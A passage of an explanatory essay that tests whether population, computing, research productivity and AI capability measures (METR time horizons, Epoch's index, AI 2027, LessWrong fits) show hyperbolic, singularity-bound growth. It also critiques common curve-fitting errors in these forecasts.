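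Nagy and colleagues could not choose among the three remaining curves. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the broken exponential beat the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the hyperbola beat the double exponential in four, but the differences were too small to mean much. They also calculated the hyperbola's blow-up date for each series, but the uncertainties were "much too large to enable any meaningful timing".

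Their result is therefore evidence for faster-than-exponential growth over the long run, but gives no particular support to a blow-up. Even the faster growth could come from a single jump, such as the one Nordhaus found. Nagy and colleagues are wary of that interpretation because if one break is allowed, more could be too. They also quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that anyone can tell a story by choosing the segments. This is a fair objection to forecasting with a broken exponential. As a description of the past, though, a break in the 1940s has an obvious cause, since engineers replaced gears with electronics, and Nordhaus's series shows no acceleration over the next four decades for a smooth curve to explain.

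An appendix to the paper derives the hyperbola without assuming that knowledge speeds its own growth. Suppose an innovation needs many separate steps, each finished at a random time, and arrives when the last one is complete. Standard results on the maximum of many random numbers, together with an assumption about how costs add up, then give the same family of curves. Growth is hyperbolic if all the steps are certain to be finished by some fixed date, and the curve blows up on that date. The derivation therefore assumes a deadline, but it shows that even a perfect hyperbolic fit would not prove that knowledge was speeding its own growth.

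A related study by Nagy and others in 2013 compared two rules for falling costs across many technologies. Moore's law, in its general form, says that costs fall exponentially with time. Wright's law says that they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. An outside engineer quoted by MIT News found it surprising that both fitted past data equally well. When production grows exponentially, the two rules predict the same curve, so a plot of cost against time can't show whether invention or growing production made a technology cheaper.

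Computing costs have not followed the accelerating curves of 2011 since then. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing, and found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly but that the fall had slowed since the mid-2010s. Both the hyperbola and the double exponential predict that it would speed up. The slowdown does not show that computing is near a ceiling.

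### More researchers for the same growth

A growth rate can hold steady while the effort needed to sustain it rises. For nearly half a century, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew by about 35 per cent a year. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Charles Jones (of the research equation) and colleagues calculated that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They define research productivity as the percentage growth rate divided by the number of researchers, and for chips it fell by 6.8 per cent a year.

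In the 2017 version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues report that research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and at similar rates for cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms they studied. For the United States as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. They measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

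The decline in research productivity depends on how one counts ideas. Bloom and colleagues count equal percentage improvements as equal numbers of ideas, so going from a million transistors to two million counts the same as going from a thousand to two thousand. If one instead counts transistors added per researcher, chip research has become more than 100,000 times as productive. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

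For growth laws, percentages are the right measure. Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the growth rate gives the parameter β in Jones's equation, if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. For chips this is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. For the whole economy, with growth of 2 per cent a year or less, it is at least 2.5. If artificial researchers became more numerous in proportion to what research had achieved, the feedback exponent would be about 1.8 for chips and −0.5 or lower for the economy. Chip research could then blow up, while research like that in the rest of the economy would slow down. (Duplicated research would lower both estimates of β, but chips would stay above 1 and the economy below it.)

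These two values are so far apart that they might be measuring different things. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues object in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026) that one can always match the data by choosing a new β for each industry and period. They mainly object that Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from economic growth, which also depends on regulation, competition and much else.

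Fort and colleagues counted patents instead, using records of all American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, as Bloom and colleagues would expect. But patents per dollar of research rose, even when frequently cited or breakthrough patents were given more weight. In the late 1970s, doubling a firm's research spending was associated with about 20 per cent more patents, and by the 2010s with about 39 per cent more, though the relationship may not be causal. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken, but the growth that patents could not explain declined.

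An article in Asterisk concludes from evidence of this kind that markets have become worse at turning inventions into productivity, while research has remained effective. Fort and colleagues attribute another explanation to Ekerdt and Wu, which is that research draws in people less suited to it as it expands. That would lower average productivity for a while even if ideas were no harder to find.

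Patents are an imperfect measure too, and Fort and colleagues concede that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and be getting scarcer. Their objection is stronger against the figures for firms and the whole economy than against those for chips, because Bloom and colleagues measured chip density directly, and regulation or a lack of competition doesn't change how many transistors fill a given area of a finished chip. The number of researchers may even understate how much the effort to improve chips has grown, since Jurvetson estimated that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years.

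### Exponential, faster or slowing

None of these series follows the quadratic law, and only the long technology series clearly grow faster than a single exponential.

| Series | Period | Growth rate | Closest growth law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific publications | 1675 to 2018 | Between 2.9% and 5.6%, rising and falling | Exponential, in steps |
| Stored information | 1986 to 2007 | 23% on average | Too short to tell |
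| Knowledge index of Wang and colleagues | 1920 to 2020 | Falling as the index rises | Linear |
| Transistors per chip | Early 1970s to 2010s | About 35% | Exponential, with ever more researchers |
| Computing power per dollar | 1850 to 2006 | Near zero, then 22% to 74% | Faster than exponential overall, irregular after 1945 |
| Six information technologies | Mostly from the nineteenth century | Rising | Faster than exponential, exact form unknown |

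There are few signs of saturation. Wang and colleagues cite a 2009 study that found slowing growth in Wikipedia, and the logistic curve fits slightly better in the physical and technical sciences. Computing costs have fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s, which might be an early sign, but progress in computing also slowed in the 1970s and then recovered.

Moravec's model predicts that knowledge grows linearly and computing power grows exponentially during the period when people do all the research. But the model assumes a constant number of researchers, and the number the chip industry needs has grown 18-fold.

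## Measurements of AI progress

In Moravec's and Kendiukhov's models, growth can become hyperbolic only once machines do a large share of the research that improves them. AI systems now do part of the research at the companies that build them, so recent measurements of AI are the first that could show a shift to hyperbolic growth.

### Task lengths that keep doubling

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an AI system six attempts at every task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.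 The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, but AI is usually several times faster. A system with that horizon solves some two-hour tasks more reliably than others, rather than solving each one half the time. METR first put the horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

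In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated how fast the horizon of the best models doubles.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old figures for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time gets shorter down each column, but this doesn't establish that growth is heading for a blow-up, because the three periods overlap and a single change of pace would produce the same pattern. Suppose the horizon doubled every ten months until the end of 2023 and every three months in 2024 and 2025. The average doubling time would then be 6 months since 2019, 3.9 months since 2023 and 3 months since 2024, close to METR's figures. Growth in this example is exponential both before and after the change,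 so it never reaches infinity in finite time. The same is true of double-exponential growth, even though its doubling time shrinks at every step.

The quadratic law fails a simpler check. Under that law, the time left until the horizon becomes infinite is 1 divided by its relative growth rate, so a horizon that doubles every 89 days has about 128 days left. Counting from Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025, the newest model in the January table, the horizon should have become infinite in the spring of 2026.

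The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. With the new set, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. These changes alone made growth since 2023 look faster. The measurements are least reliable for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. It put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729 minutes.

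In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. Most of the tasks had become too easy. This makes it harder to distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth, because the two curves differ most at the top.

In November, METR published a new round of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests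 useful.

Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from the tasks rather than from faster progress in AI.

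### The same trend as a straight line

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen in roughly a straight line since 2024. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), cites Epoch's estimate of a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI calculates its own version of the index and finds a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

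The index's linear growth is consistent with the time horizon's exponential growth because the index behaves like the logarithm of the horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. The rule applies to the horizon at 80 per cent success, a stricter version that METR also calculates. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, almost exactly what METR found for the period since 2023.

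Ord gives chess as another example. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is a logarithmic measure of the odds of winning, so those odds have improved exponentially. Neither scale is the natural one, so whether AI progress is exponential depends on the measure chosen.

The choice of scale matters less for whether progress is heading for a blow-up, because if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too. If the horizon grew hyperbolically, the index would therefore curve upwards, with each further five points taking less time than the last. There is little sign of this in the index so far. The difference between 14 and 16.4 points is small, and the figures come from different periods and different versions of the index.

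### Blow-up dates on LessWrong

Soon after GPT-5 came out, a user of LessWrong, an online forum with many members who work on AI, fitted METR's horizons with the curve

H = C/(t* − t)^q

H is the time horizon and q sets the shape of the curve. Like Johansen and Sornette, the user reasoned by analogy with phase transitions in physics. The fit gave a blow-up date for each value of q.

| q | Feedback exponent | Blow-up date | Time from month-long tasks to infinity |
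|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month |
| 3 | 1.33 | 15 November 2026 | 4 months |
| 4 | 1.25 | 29 May 2027 | 7 months |
| 5 | 1.2 | 11 December 2027 | 12 months |

The first three dates have passed, the third of them two days after von Foerster's, and no time horizon has become infinite.

On this curve, H grows at a rate proportional to H^(1+1/q). The exponent is 1.5 when q = 2, as in quadratic-hyperbolic growth, and a larger q means weaker feedback. The forum discussion reversed this relation at one point, attributing q = 2 to stronger feedback than in the quadratic law.

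The hyperbolas seemed to fit much better than an exponential. Another user then read the code and found that the first had fitted the two kinds of curve by different methods. The code fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves, which makes the largest values count most, but it fitted the exponential to their logarithms, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. It then judged both by a measure of error that favours the first method. The second user tried each curve both ways:

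| Curve | Error when fitted to the horizons | Error when fitted to their logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola with q = 2 | 0.209 | 6.9 |
| Exponential | 0.107 | 1.29 |

The original post compared 0.209 with 1.29. When the errors are compared within each column, the exponential has the smaller error in both. The first user agreed and corrected the post. METR had already found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola for AI models released up to March 2025.

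The exponential's fit to the data does not establish that growth is exponential, because a double exponential fitted about equally well and an S-shaped curve, which has more adjustable parameters, fitted slightly better. The double exponential predicts much faster growth from here than the exponential does, and the S-shaped curve predicts much slower growth.

The growth rate in the data and the user's choice of q almost entirely determine the dates in the table. A hyperbola growing at a relative rate g has q/g years left before it blows up. The corrected exponential grows at 184 per cent a year (continuously compounded), so each increase of 1 in q should delay the blow-up by 1/1.84 years, or 198 days. Successive dates in the table are between 181 and 196 days apart.

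The data fit better with a large q. The error kept falling until q reached about 40, where the feedback exponent is 1.025 and the blow-up would come in the mid-2040s. The user set those values aside because of two assumptions about how the curve should behave. The first was that q should be close to 1, as similar exponents in physics usually are. The second was that an AI that can do month-long tasks should, on one view, be only a few months from doing tasks of any length.

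### A Tuesday in 2034

Pedersen's half-serious essay *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) fits hyperbolas to five measures:

- scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test for language models
- the amount of text that a dollar buys from a model
- the time between major model releases
- the yearly number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI
- the share of code that the assistant Copilot writes

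Pedersen noticed a problem with fitting hyperbolas that other forecasters have missed. A hyperbola with a very distant blow-up date is almost a straight line, so if a measure is growing linearly, the fit keeps improving as the date moves further away. The "best" date is then the latest one the program tests. Pedersen therefore accepted a date only if the fit got worse on both sides of it.

Only the number of papers passed the test, and its fitted hyperbola goes to infinity on a Tuesday in 2034. Leaving out any of the other four measures did not change the date. Copilot's share had only two data points, which a hyperbola with two adjustable parameters fits perfectly. When a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond. He jokingly concludes that machines are improving steadily while people's excitement about them grows hyperbolically.

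Even the excitement may be growing exponentially rather than hyperbolically. The test compares a hyperbola only with a straight line, and an exponential is also curved. For a count that grows at a steady 25 per cent a year, the hyperbola that best matches its slope and curvature goes to infinity about nine years after the middle of the data. The claim about machines is also too strong. Pedersen took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting it, so a straight line there means exponential growth. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent.

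### Doublings that each take 10 per cent less time

The best-known forecast that allows for a finite-time blow-up is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. One of its supporting models estimates when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's programming far faster and more cheaply than a person. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success, which the forecasters put at 15 minutes with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about 40 per cent probability each to exponential growth and to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

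The superexponential option is a hyperbola with a feedback exponent of 1.15. The doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.6 months and so on, each 10% shorter than the last, so infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total.

| Time since the start | Exponential option | Superexponential option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 22.5 months | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| 45 months | 256 hours | infinite |

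The hyperbolic and exponential curves differ by a factor of three halfway to the date when the hyperbolic curve becomes infinite. That difference is smaller than the width of METR's range for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5.

The forecasters had two main reasons to expect each doubling to take less time than the last. For people, moving from one-day to two-day tasks seems a bigger step than moving from one-month to two-month tasks, which requires few new skills. Growth had also sped up in 2024. They also considered the argument that a superhuman AI should have an infinite horizon, but were unsure of it because people, too, fail more often at longer tasks.

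The computational physicist who writes as titotal criticised the model in June 2025. The time until the horizon becomes infinite is the first doubling time divided by the 10 per cent, regardless of the starting horizon. An AI that could do only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still reach an infinite horizon before the end of 2029. When a reader changed the starting horizon in the full model from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. The forecasters had treated the 10 per cent as certain, while varying many less important numbers.

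In the critique, titotal also doubted that the time horizon gets easier to extend as it grows, because language models learn from examples and the internet has far more tutorials for hour-long tasks than for year-long ones. Another objection was to fitting complicated curves to 11 data points. To show why, titotal fitted METR's data with two curves that each have three adjustable numbers and fit the past data equally well. By 2030, one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

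The model accounted for AI speeding up research separately from the shortening of the doublings. It multiplied the pace of research as AI improves, so even its "exponential" option grew faster than exponentially. When run backwards, this part of the model implied that AI research was already about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated a gain of 3 to 30 per cent.

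In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters conceded a few outright errors. Correcting the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved one forecaster's median for this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters defended modelling by arguing that the alternative is intuition alone, and that combining the two is better. That is reasonable, but this forecast still depended mostly on intuition, because the guess that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last implies a blow-up and roughly determines its date.

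METR's later results count more against AI 2027's forecast graph than against the idea of superexponential growth. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, and a commenter pointed out that the graph's superexponential line stood at 4 hours for the end of that year. By Naam's account, Claude Mythos Preview then reached 4 hours in early 2026, so the graph was too optimistic by only months. The forecasters acknowledged that the line was only a sketch, and the superexponential option in the table gives between one and two hours for the end of 2025.

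### When infinity means no mistakes

Suppose an AI system makes on average one mistake in every ten hours of work, a rate of 0.1 per hour, and its makers reduce that rate by 0.02 each year. The average time between mistakes rises from 10 hours to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, and becomes infinite after five years. These times lie exactly on a hyperbola and obey the quadratic law. But the makers improved the system by the same amount every year, with no feedback, and on the blow-up date it simply stops making mistakes.

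Ord gives time between failures as an example of a harmless infinity. It becomes infinite when a system stops making errors, but the percentage of correct answers only reaches 100. A similar infinity appears in the equations that Karl Schwarzschild published for a black hole in 1916. A term becomes infinite at the hole's outer boundary, and it took physicists decades to show that this was a "coordinate singularity", which disappears when one measures positions differently. The infinity at the hole's centre remains.

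Similarly, METR's horizon would become infinite if a system could reliably solve the kinds of tasks in METR's collection at any length. Ord notes that such a system could still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples, or thinking of anything original, and that another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power. He adds that the horizon measures duration, not speed, so its growth is no reason to expect generation times to shrink towards zero.

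Even if METR found a real blow-up in the time horizon, it would be weak evidence for a Singularity. The efficiency with which AI uses computing power is a better candidate for the stock in a feedback loop, because more efficient systems can do more research. But Ord doubts that even unlimited efficiency would be enough for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. The failed test designs in METR's November update are an example.

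### How much AI speeds up AI research

A growth curve can bend for many reasons, so a better way to look for feedback is to ask how much faster AI research goes because of AI. METR investigated this inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the results:

- Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.
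- On Anthropic's own index of test results, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8.
- METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant and that little of the work was fully autonomous.

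This is the most direct evidence of feedback in the subject, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic removed most of the material that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR warned that the index covers tasks with easily verified answers, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look fast.

Naam argues that the acceleration partly reflects Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of it. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* takes METR's report as a sign that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, may be less than a year away. But it grants that someone looking only at publicly released models could see one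 jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace.

If growth is hyperbolic, the 1.9-fold speed-up implies a blow-up in the autumn of 2027. On any hyperbola, the relative growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the blow-up. The midpoints of METR's two periods are about 16 months apart, so if growth was 1.9 times as fast in the second, the time left at its midpoint, in April 2026, was 16/0.9, or about 18 months. The ends of METR's range give the beginning of 2027 and the end of 2028. But if the pace of research doubled once and stays there, Anthropic's index follows a steeper straight line and there is no blow-up. Two growth rates are not enough to distinguish these cases, but a third, from the year to October 2027, would help a good deal.

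OpenAI's figures describe the work itself. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often its AI agents complete research tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages hide large differences between types of job. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's researchers now get 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of their own, up from 0.5. They still credited people with most of the main ideas behind recent models, although one said that an agent had suggested important ones. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

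Naam thinks this kind of data refutes the famous charts. He calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after allowing for impossible assignments and faulty tools, and agents at Google only on tasks of about 9 minutes. Estimates from the Epoch index and METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap was predictable, because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the estimates three or four times too long.

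Naam also finds that the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts imply. A rough calculation from the four figures in the table suggests that the growth rate depends on the level of success chosen. When METR's type of curve is fitted to each month's two figures, the 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16 between March and October. The 50 per cent horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. Agents have become much more likely to complete a long task but only a little more reliable on short ones. This matters for research because someone has to check the work of an agent that fails one time in five.

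### From a speed-up to the returns on research

A single speed-up, however large, does not show whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic. Ord describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues that applies Charles Jones's equation to artificial researchers. A blow-up therefore again requires λ, the return on extra researchers, to exceed β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

METR's figures are not enough to determine λ. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the speed-up at Anthropic, it has multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7. The same increase would take 1.7 times as many researchers if λ is 1, and three times as many if λ is 0.5. In informal polls, some of Anthropic's staff said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. If this were true of everyone, λ would be only about 0.2, and a blow-up would require ideas to get harder to find only very slowly. METR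 treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its employees do. But without a measure of how much research labour AI has added, any λ between 0.2 and 1 is possible, and β is even harder to estimate.

METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the following 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the investigation. Progress can also be rapid without being hyperbolic. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the growth law stayed the same, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace.

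## Statistical tests: what a fitted curve can say about the future

Exponential and hyperbolic growth look almost the same in early data but lead to very different futures. The next table shows the two stocks from the earlier example. Both start at 1 and initially grow at 2 per cent a year, but one grows exponentially while the other follows the quadratic law and blows up in year 50.

| Year | Hyperbola | Exponential | Gap | Largest gap so far with the best-matching exponential |
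|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.221 | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 1.667 | 1.492 | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 30 | 2.5 | 1.822 | 37% | 5% |
| 40 | 5 | 2.226 | 125% | 16% |

The fourth column makes the curves look easier to tell apart than they are. Nobody knows the true starting value and growth rate, so anyone fitting an exponential to hyperbolic data will choose the values that match best. For the first 20 years, an exponential that starts at 0.984 and grows at 2.55 per cent a year stays within 1.6 per cent of the hyperbola.

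Historical data are rarely that accurate. The population estimates that Von Foerster and colleagues used typically differ from their curve by 7 per cent. In the example, the gap between the hyperbola and the best-matching exponential does not reach 7 per cent until year 33, two-thirds of the way to the blow-up. Many independent measurements could reveal a smaller gap, because their errors would average out.

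A longer series makes it easier to tell a hyperbola from an exponential if the stock has multiplied many times over. The gap between the hyperbola and the best-matching exponential is only 3 per cent for data that cover one doubling, but about 25 per cent for three. But if a stock that follows the quadratic law is now growing at 2 per cent a year, its last three doublings took 350 years. A series that long relies on old figures, and estimates of world population in 1700 are uncertain by about 25 per cent. It is also more likely to include a change of growth law, like the one Yakovenko found around 1700.

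### Common faults in fitting

A comparison of curves is unfair if the measure of error favours one of them. The LessWrong post *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* made this mistake, and so did *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which fitted several curves to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI models. A logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, whereas the paper fitted the logistic curve to the horizons themselves and then scored both curves on the horizons.

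Ge and colleagues also scored a model that combines an exponential for an AI's basic abilities with a second exponential for its reasoning. METR's single exponential is practically a special case of this model, so if both fits had minimised the same error, the combined model would have done at least as well. Its error was instead 2,875, more than eight times as large as METR's. Comparing the scores can therefore be misleading, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that it is not fair.

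They also point out that METR reported an R² of 0.98 for its exponential. R² is high for almost any smooth curve fitted to a series that keeps rising. In the example above, an exponential fitted to the logarithms of a perfect hyperbola has an R² of 0.996 over the first 20 years and 0.96 over the first 40. METR's direct comparison of an exponential with a hyperbola is therefore better evidence than its R².

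Most fitting methods also assume that the errors in different data points are independent. In historical series they often aren't, because a wrong guess about one large country can distort the world total for centuries. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.8, 24 estimates determine an average only about as precisely as three independent ones. Von Foerster and colleagues removed estimates that looked copied, but they used ordinary least squares, which doesn't account for errors that persist from one date to the next. Their margin of 5.5 years is probably too narrow for this reason alone.

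Adding an adjustable number to a curve improves the fit but makes the blow-up date less certain. In the curve C/(t* − t)^q, a larger q can offset a later blow-up date t*, so Johansen and Sornette could not settle the date with a simple fit. Moving the date from 2030 to 2050 improved the fit to recent population figures but worsened it for the early ones. According to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), studies that used more data than the 1960 paper have put q between 0.7 and 1. At 2 per cent growth, the blow-up is 35 years away if q is 0.7 and 50 years away if q is 1.

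Judging the fit by eye makes this worse. *End of the world in 2026?* includes an app for adjusting the 1960 formula by hand, and suggests that a blow-up in 2100 with a q of 1.17 also fits reasonably well. But on that curve, population grows by only 0.9 per cent a year between 1960 and 1974, while the actual rate was 2.1 per cent.

The last few data points strongly affect the predicted date of a singularity, because a hyperbola rises most there. Bellina and colleagues consider a reliable date "almost impossible" to estimate, partly because it can change substantially depending on which observation is last. The choice of data can even determine whether a model predicts a date at all. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel found that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if a key parameter is estimated from more recent data.

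Von Foerster and colleagues were confident partly because their forecast reached only 4 per cent beyond their data in years. But their curve had doubled only about five times in the previous two millennia, and it would have to double infinitely many times within the forecast period.

### What a sound comparison needs

A comparison that avoids these faults needs:

- one measure of error for all the curves, normally percentage errors if the stock has grown many times over
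- data held back from the fit, covering a period long enough for the curves to separate
- an interval for the blow-up date (if q is free to vary and the interval has no upper end, the data do not rule out an exponential)
- rival curves that include a logistic and an exponential whose growth rate changes once or twice

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) meets several of these requirements. Epoch AI took four measures of AI progress, including its own index and METR's time horizon, and fitted eight curves to each, among them a straight line, a line with a break and a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the earliest data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether leaving out observations changed which curve did best.

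Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so the lines for that measure represent exponential growth. Several other curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI gave no precise growth rate.

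The study is a limited test of the quadratic law. None of the eight curves approaches a ceiling, so the study did not test a logistic curve. Six months is also a short time to distinguish curves that separate slowly. Finally, Epoch AI fitted its hyperbola to the logarithm of the time horizon, which makes the curve far more explosive than a hyperbola fitted to the horizon itself.

The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of curve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task length at which an AI is still more reliable than people. On this measure the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months on METR's measure over the same period. But as the AI's success rate approaches the human rate at every length, the task length at which the two rates are equal can grow very quickly, even if the AI improves steadily.

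### A date that should not move

A simpler test of the quadratic law needs only growth rates. Under this law, the time left before the blow-up is 1 divided by the relative growth rate, so adding that time to the year of measurement should give the same date whichever year is used.

The next table applies this to world population, using Johansen and Sornette's milestones up to 1999 and UN estimates after that. The dates are calculations, not anyone's forecasts. Each comes from the hyperbola through the first and last figures of the period, except in the last row, where dividing 1 by 0.9 per cent gives 111 years.

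| Period | Growth per year | Implied blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 to 1927 | 0.6% | 2050 |
| 1927 to 1960 | 1.2% | 2026 |
| 1960 to 1974 | 2.1% | 2016 |
| 1974 to 1987 | 1.7% | 2039 |
| 1987 to 1999 | 1.5% | 2059 |
| 2000 to 2020 | 1.2% | 2092 |
| 2023 | 0.9% | 2134 |

In the mid-1960s, the projected date of the blow-up was about 2016. It is now about 2134, so the date has moved later by more than a century in less than 60 years.

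The speed at which the date recedes also gives the feedback exponent, which is 2 minus the number of years the date recedes each year. Under the quadratic law, the date does not move. Under exponential growth, the time left never changes, so the date recedes by one year every year. The date for population has receded by about two years every year since the 1960s, so the exponent is roughly zero. An exponent of zero means linear growth, and the world has added about a billion people every 12 years since 1974.

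Before the 1960s the date moved earlier, so growth was accelerating even faster than it would under the quadratic law. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* also looks at relative growth rates and concludes that the 1960 formula best describes about 290 years of growth, before the pattern reversed in the last six decades. The dates in the table suggest a looser fit, since they range from 2050 to 2016 even before the reversal.

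Computing power per dollar fails the test too. Nordhaus's growth rates for six periods between 1945 and 2006 give blow-up dates of 1952, 1962, 1973, 1985, 1991 and 2002. Each date is within five years of the middle of its period. On average, the predicted date moved later by about one year per year, as it would under exponential growth.

The test also works for Roodman's curve for world output if the time left is adjusted for weaker feedback. The average growth rate for 1950 to 1970 implies a date of about 1998, and the rate for 2010 to 2019 implies about 2066. But the first period includes the post-war boom, so these two dates alone would prove little. The population date is stronger evidence because it has moved later in every period since the 1960s.

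### The record of published dates

Many of the published forecasts cannot be checked yet. The table includes a date that Korotayev obtained from economic data and published in 2009, four years after it had passed. Bellina and colleagues mention that this date is close to the 2008 financial crisis, but they consider that essentially a coincidence.

| Forecast | Year made | Data | Blow-up date | Outcome by late 2026 |
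|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | World population | November 2026 | Passed; growth has slowed since about 1970 |
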